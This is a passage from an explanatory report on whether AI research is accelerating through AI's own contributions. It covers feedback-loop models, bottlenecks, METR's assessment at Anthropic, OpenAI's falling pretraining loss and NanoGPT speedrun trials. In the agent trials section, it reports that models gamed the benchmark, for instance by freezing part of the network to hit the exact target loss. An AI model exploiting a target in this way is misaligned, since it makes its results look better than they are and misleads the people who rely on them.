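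Both figures are uncertain. When Tadepalli repeatedly drew the inputs from plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. This share depends on the choice of ranges, and the model leaves out compute for experiments and training, so it is not a 49% probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

This result is compatible with the finding that the loop is currently too weak, because a loop can start below the threshold and cross it as AI takes over more research. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI's present contribution is large enough, while Tadepalli asked what happens in the long run if automation keeps spreading at recent rates.

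### Other bottlenecks

Training compute could weaken the link from efficiency to capability. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods have improved by about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version, capability would be

$$C = \min(A,T) \times T$$

where $T$ is training compute. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to 200 does nothing. A developer with fixed compute would eventually stop gaining from better algorithms. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their budgets were growing. With fixed budgets, they might look for methods that work at smaller scales.

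A shortage of useful data could weaken the same link. Fresh text is running short, and people may struggle to write useful demonstrations for models that surpass them. Self-training works best where results are easy to check. Much of AI research allows quick tests, whereas progress in biology may depend on slow and expensive experiments.

Human judgement is a bottleneck if AI cannot choose good problems or recognise promising ideas. Under Tadepalli's central assumptions, automating half of research tasks could raise research output at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour. Automating 90% would raise that limit to about 370-fold. The bottleneck would therefore ease quickly as automation spread, but remain severe if AI could automate only the easier half of tasks.

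AI might also speed up only some parts of model training, and the rest would limit the overall speedup, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the neglected part becomes the bottleneck. Improvements to existing programs can also reach a limit. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

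In the METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill conclude that the evidence for any single bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That makes the possibility worth taking seriously, but it does not show that the loop is strong enough to sustain such an acceleration. Several modest bottlenecks can together weaken the loop considerably, because the elasticities multiply. In the earlier example, the loop through capability contributed 0.8 of a total elasticity of 1.2. If three bottlenecks each reduced that contribution by 20%, it would fall to 0.41 and the total to 0.81.

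### Narrow and broad acceleration

The feedback loop depends only on capabilities that improve AI research. A model could become much better at making code faster or lowering training loss without improving as quickly at running a business or treating patients. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which feed back into algorithmic research, from broad capabilities, which determine AI's economic value. Their condition for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate includes only the narrow capabilities.

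Broad capabilities accelerate too if rising efficiency continues to improve them at the same rate. But that effect could weaken, for example if useful data for broad tasks ran out. Let $s$ be the percentage change in the elasticity of broad capability for each 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency. Broad capabilities accelerate only if

$$a + bc + s > 1$$

where $b$ and $c$ now refer to narrow capability. If $a + bc$ is 1.2 and $s$ is −0.3, the total is 0.9. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow ever faster while the percentage growth of broad capability slowed.

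Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, because AI can improve fastest where results are easy to check. In Qwen and Gemma models, mathematics training transferred unevenly to planning and tool use, which is consistent with this view. A narrow acceleration could still become broad if it led to a fundamental advance, such as a way for models to learn new tasks from far fewer examples.

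Broad capabilities can also strengthen the loop by earning money for more chips and data. This feedback could sustain acceleration even when better algorithms alone could not, though it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build. If acceleration were narrow and brought in little extra revenue, companies would have less money to overcome a shortage of compute. For now, investors finance most of the AI companies' spending, so if they expect broad capabilities to pay off, companies can buy chips before the revenue arrives.

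## Measured speed of progress across recent model generations

If AI's contributions to AI research had begun to compound, progress would be speeding up from one model generation to the next, and AI's own work would be a large part of the reason. Several measurements from 2026 show progress speeding up, but the cause is much harder to establish, because more compute, a new training method or a good human idea can produce the same speedup.

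### Epoch's test of four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested how well different curves predicted the results of later models. A flexible curve nearly always fits past data better than a straight line, so a good fit alone cannot show that progress has accelerated. The researchers fitted eight curves to the early results on each metric, measured the errors over the next six months, then added one more result and repeated the process. The curves ranged from a single straight line, which grew slowest, to a hyperbola, which grew fastest and reaches infinity on a definite date.

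Progress clearly accelerated on Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, and a combined index of mathematics tests. It did not clearly accelerate on an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. Overall, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The acceleration remained when the researchers changed how they selected models and when they accounted for more frequent releases, which can look like faster progress.

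Several other accelerating curves, including a hyperbola, predicted almost as well as a pair of lines. The difference matters for compounding because a pair of lines describes a single change of speed, while a hyperbola describes a speed that keeps rising. We cannot yet distinguish the two using Epoch's data.

WeirdML scores rose in a straight line throughout. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and recent RL has not focused on such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change in the trend. The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and RL works best. Progress in other fields may not have sped up as much.

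Reasoning models arrived at the same time as heavier RL and more compute spent on each answer, and the test cannot separate their effects. AI labour is unlikely to have caused the change, because it began in 2024, and by February 2025 studies had still not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster.

### METR's study inside Anthropic

A later change in speed would be better evidence of a feedback loop, but recent changes are also the hardest to measure. Lee reports that David Rein of METR told readers its time horizons are "extremely noisy". Anthropic's estimates from April 2026 depend heavily on where the break in the trend is placed. The company's version of the Epoch index rose 1.86 times as fast after the break as before it when the break was placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast when it was placed at Opus 4.6, which was released two months before the newest model in the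 data.

METR had far more data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November. The work took about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and about 15 interviews.

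*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, quotes METR's judgment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

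The index estimate includes three models that Anthropic had not released, whose training ended between July and October. An estimate without the latest internal models was about 1.7. Including internal models makes the estimate more current but can exaggerate a change in speed. Earlier models also existed inside the company before their release, so a curve that dates old models by release and new ones by the end of training would bend upwards even if progress were steady.

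METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Compute could still have been growing, but steady growth alone would not make progress speed up. METR attributed most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, but said other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

That judgement is consistent with a wide range of effects from AI. Suppose the rate of progress has doubled. If AI accounts for just over half of the increase, Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.5 times its old rate without AI, so AI multiplies the rate by about 1.3. If AI accounts for all of the increase, it multiplies the rate by 2.

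Staff using the most capable internal model reported much larger gains, estimating that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Their estimate is consistent with a doubling of progress. If labour is again weighted at one third of research effort, a 12-fold gain in labour raises effort by a factor of 2.3. But a fourfold gain raises it by a factor of 1.6, which is also well within METR's range, so the measured acceleration cannot confirm the staff's estimate.

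METR found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it got more detailed information. A doubling also does not show that the acceleration sustains itself.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR's full report was about 100 pages long. In return for access, METR let Anthropic remove anything from the public version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. In a few cases, Anthropic had also withheld data from METR. METR kept the right to describe its access, to state that material was missing, and to indicate which findings depended on that material.

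Outsiders can therefore examine the index trend more easily than its explanation. To check METR's conclusion about compute, they would need to know how much each kind of training used. To check AI's share, they would need to know which improvements mattered and who or what produced them. METR's researchers also disagreed about some of the estimates, and readers cannot judge those disagreements without the redacted evidence.

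In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but added that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up research. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster.

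### Productivity from the inside

A controlled trial is the most direct way to measure that speed-up. In one that METR ran in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer on their tasks when they used AI. METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the least willing to give it up, so the trial likely underestimates the gain.

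Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, the median estimates were that AI had increased the value of respondents' work 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question, and their speed threefold. On one question, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3-fold for March 2025 and twofold for March 2026, and forecast 2.5-fold for March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they had in mind earlier trials in which developers overestimated how much AI had helped them.

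Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive, even though coding is only part of their job. The argument assumes that a line of code is as useful and concise as before, but AI may write longer programs for the same purpose. Others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

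A model's training reflects research done months earlier with older AI tools. Any estimate of how much AI contributed to a model should therefore use the productivity gains from that earlier period. Anthropic's researchers reported a median twofold gain from Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview, but only the earlier tools could have helped create Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd doubts that AI had made researchers productive enough to explain the jump in that model's scores, especially since engineers tend to overestimate such gains. The lag is also consistent with METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025.

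### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's pretraining data show a larger and more sudden change. *Perplexity and Intelligence* plots the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this plot. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's newest internal model.

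The ratio is so high partly because the earlier period includes a long plateau. Loss fell from 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which came out at most about a year later. It then hardly moved until GPT-5.2, as thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out. Pretraining has therefore sped up greatly since the plateau, but loss is falling at most twice as fast in 2026 as it did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

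During that plateau, OpenAI's models still improved a great deal through RL and reasoning, and so did Anthropic's. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost equal pretraining loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. So there appear to have been two accelerations with different causes. Reasoning models raised scores from 2024 while pretraining loss barely changed, and from early 2026 pretraining loss began to fall quickly. RL after pretraining cannot explain the second change, because OpenAI measured the models before RL.

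OpenAI's Pachocki attributes the 2026 improvement mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. However, AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI knows the causes better than outsiders do, but it has not published a breakdown that others could check.

The compute needed to reach the same loss without better methods depends on the loss floor, which is unknown. Qin's scaling law gives a rough estimate, though it comes from much smaller models and different text. If the floor were zero, lowering loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 3 times the compute. With a floor of 0.5 it would take about 14 times, and with 0.65 about 150 times. The same fall could therefore reflect an ordinary increase in compute or a very large advance in method. In either case, steady growth in compute alone would make loss fall more slowly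 over time, so a faster fall requires faster growth in compute, better methods or both.

Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample of code is small, but this matters less when every model predicts the same text, because an unusually hard passage raises all their losses. Leakage would be more serious, because if later models had trained on code that closely resembled the sample, their loss would fall without a matching gain in general ability.

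The results may also be distorted by a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, and models from GPT-4o onwards used another. If the newer one puts more text into each token, an equally good model will have a higher loss per token. With 5% more text per token, a loss of 0.91 would become about 0.96 with no change in ability. An uncorrected switch could hide progress in 2024 and make the later acceleration look too large. It could not produce the fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

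With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same sample with the same tokeniser. It got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for GPT-5.6 Sol and far below GPT-4's 0.91. Because another developer's model also scored this low, leakage is less likely to have produced the whole improvement, but this single result cannot confirm the improvement's timing or speed.

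### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public competitions show the work behind each improvement in much more detail. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers try to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 successive records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speed-up. Every record was set on the same eight processors, so extra computing power cannot explain the gain.

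METR estimated how much human work this progress took. Two leading contributors reported spending an average of 24 hours on each of six records, which together improved the time by 9.8%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on every record from the code and discussions, then raised the estimates because the model had missed much of the time contributors spent on experiments. The total was about 1,650 hours, worth $250,000 at $150 an hour.

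The first 18 records cost about $200 for each 1% of improvement. Most of them borrowed or adapted existing methods, so the estimate leaves out much of the original research. Later records cost about $2,500 per 1%, or 16 hours of work. At that rate, halving the training time takes about 1,100 hours of work.

That cost stayed roughly constant while training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. METR relates this to a version of Jones's model of innovation:

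$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = R\,A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is efficiency, $R$ is research effort, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If doubling $A$ does not change the effort needed to raise it by another 1%, then $2^\beta$ is about 1 and $\beta$ is about zero. In such a field, past progress would not slow future progress, and any help from better models would make progress accelerate.

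METR doubts that $\beta$ would stay near zero over a wider range. Its estimates of hours are also weak, since the language model's figures often differed greatly from the contributors'. The contributors said that their tools and intuition improved with practice while the remaining ideas became harder to find, and these effects may have cancelled out. Both contributors also spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and the published code does not show those attempts.

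### Agents against a human price

METR then gave six AI models the 78th record, from March 2026, and asked them to improve it without human help. Each model could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running itself and on experiments with 32 processors. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. Opus 4.8 improved the record the most, by about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 at about 1%.

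METR compares agents with people using an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better buy only below that budget. The horizon for Opus 4.8 was $3,300, which would buy a 1.3% improvement at the human rate, the same as the agent achieved. With $10,000, people would be expected to gain about 4%, far more than the agent did. An agent whose returns never fell behind those of people would have no such horizon and could replace them on that task at any budget.

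The horizon depends heavily on the human price:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR regards the middle row as its best estimate. Experiments made up about 70% to 90% of the agents' costs. A more economical setup would make the same improvements cheaper but probably wouldn't produce many more, because the gains had largely flattened out.

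The competition's maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting, which leaves gains of 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer praised a faster way of loading data that GPT-5.5 found by examining how long each training step took. But both models mostly adjusted settings, and some changes exploited the exact target loss of 3.28, for instance by freezing part of the network just before the loss reached it. Such tricks are unlikely to help train other models.

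These results are a poor guide to the strongest models at the end of 2026. The gains rose from zero to 1.5% between models only about a year apart, and Anthropic's three unreleased models finished training in the same month as METR's test or later. The starting point was harder to improve on than a purely human record because it already included some improvements by AI. METR also tried an older record, but found that the models' training data contained information about what came after it. The test measured agents working alone, so it did not measure how much they help a researcher who directs them.

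### Low apples and high apples

Agents that improve the best human work and then stall do not fit the usual models of automated research, in which AI either makes people more productive or replaces them. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. An agent picks faster than a person, but it can reach only the low ones. The share of apples left is

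$$\lambda\,e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share within the agent's reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples.

Suppose an agent can reach 20% of all possible improvements and one run finds 86% of those, or 17% of the total. A second run of the same length adds only another 2%, because few improvements within the agent's reach remain. So even if one run is worth a week of human work, a developer cannot get two weeks' worth by running the agent twice. Cunningham and Shetty give rough estimates of a week and a month for the human work that agents could contribute to a well-optimised program in March 2026.

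The model also implies a point at which to switch from agents to people. The next dollar is equally useful on either when the share of low apples that the agent has yet to pick falls to

$$u = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}\cdot\frac{r_H}{r_A-r_H}$$

If the agent can reach 20% of the apples and finds them 20 times as fast per dollar as a person, $u$ is 0.21, so the switch to people comes when the agent has picked 79% of the apples it can reach. People then continue at their old proportional rate, so the agent has moved progress forward once without making it permanently faster.

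A stronger agent can find improvements that weaker agents couldn't, so each new generation brings another jump in capability. If developers release models often enough, the jumps look like steady acceleration. Whether the process sustains itself depends on how many improvements are just beyond the current agents' abilities. In terms of METR's time horizon, each doubling must allow agents to find enough improvements to more than double the horizon of the next generation. If many improvements are easy to find but few harder ones exist, progress can speed up for a few generations and then fade.

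The model predicts larger gains where people have searched less thoroughly. An agent run by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried about 700 changes to a small training program over two days. It kept about 20, which together made training about 11% more efficient. The speedrun agents gained much less from a program that dozens of people had already optimised, though the comparison is loose because the programs and agents differed. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best where tests are cheap, such as improving the instructions given to a finished model. They expect agents to do worst in pretraining, where a developer may need an expensive run to learn whether an idea works at full scale.

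The simple model leaves out some ways people and agents help each other. A human discovery can open up new improvements for agents to make, such as adjusting the settings of a new design. People can also use agents to test their own ideas faster. Both effects could turn some of the one-time jumps into lasting acceleration.

### Four causes of the same curve

More compute, RL, human ideas and AI labour could each have produced the recent acceleration, and they affect the measurements differently:

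| Cause | Expected pattern | Useful test |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | Loss and scores improve roughly as existing scaling laws predict | Train with the new methods on an old budget |
| RL | Scores rise while pretraining loss stays flat | Apply new RL to an old pretrained model |
| Human ideas | Models need less compute, regardless of how much researchers use AI | Trace each improvement to the people who proposed it |
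| AI labour | Research speeds up after teams receive a better model | Give similar teams different models |

The evidence on compute differs between companies. METR ruled out faster scaling of training compute as the cause at Anthropic, while OpenAI named compute as one of the main causes of its falling loss. According to IT之家, Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than $10^{26}$ operations in training, which fits METR's finding. But final training is only part of a company's use of compute. If Anthropic ran many more experiments, that could have sped up its research without showing up in the training compute of its finished models.

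RL explains the 2024 acceleration better than the 2026 one. Scores rose while loss was flat, which fits this explanation, and the gains were clearest where software can check answers. If part of that rise came from a one-time catch-up in RL compute, RL's contribution should shrink as it reaches a stable share of total compute. Continued acceleration after that would need another explanation.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effects of data and methods on pretraining by training small models on different combinations of public datasets and public training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed budget of $10^{19}$ operations, better data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark performance 12-fold, and better methods reduced it 3.7-fold. A company could repeat this experiment with its own recipes from 2025 and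 2026 to find out which changes produced the recent improvement.

Such an experiment would still not show how much of the work AI did. A language model may have helped select the better data, written the code or suggested the method. Developers would have to record how ideas arose and which ones AI contributed to, then estimate how much later those ideas would have appeared without it, since a person might have found the same idea the following week. METR had access to staff attributions of this kind, but they are not public.

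The timing of improvements is another way to test whether AI labour or long-term projects drive progress. If AI labour does, improvements should come faster some months after researchers start using a much better model, especially in work that AI does well. If long-term projects do, improvements should follow those projects' schedules. The steep fall in OpenAI's loss began in early 2026, soon after a period when survey respondents estimated their gains at twofold or less. This supports OpenAI's account of the early part of the fall, but not necessarily of the later part.

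If AI research is speeding up broadly, results on benchmarks and in ordinary work should also improve together. But the slow growth Naam found in OpenAI's staff data came in months when the company's pretraining loss was falling fast. OpenAI's models may have become better at prediction without becoming much more reliable at work, or the benefits may take more than a few months to reach everyday use.

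A planned delay could provide clearer evidence. Kaplan has proposed that developers wait for a period before using a new frontier model to build its successor. If a company gave the model to some research teams immediately and to others a few months later, with the same staff and compute budgets, it could compare how long they took to reach the same improvements. It would have to assign the teams at random and keep them from sharing results. Repeating the comparison with each generation would show whether the help from a better model is growing faster than the difficulty of the next improvement.
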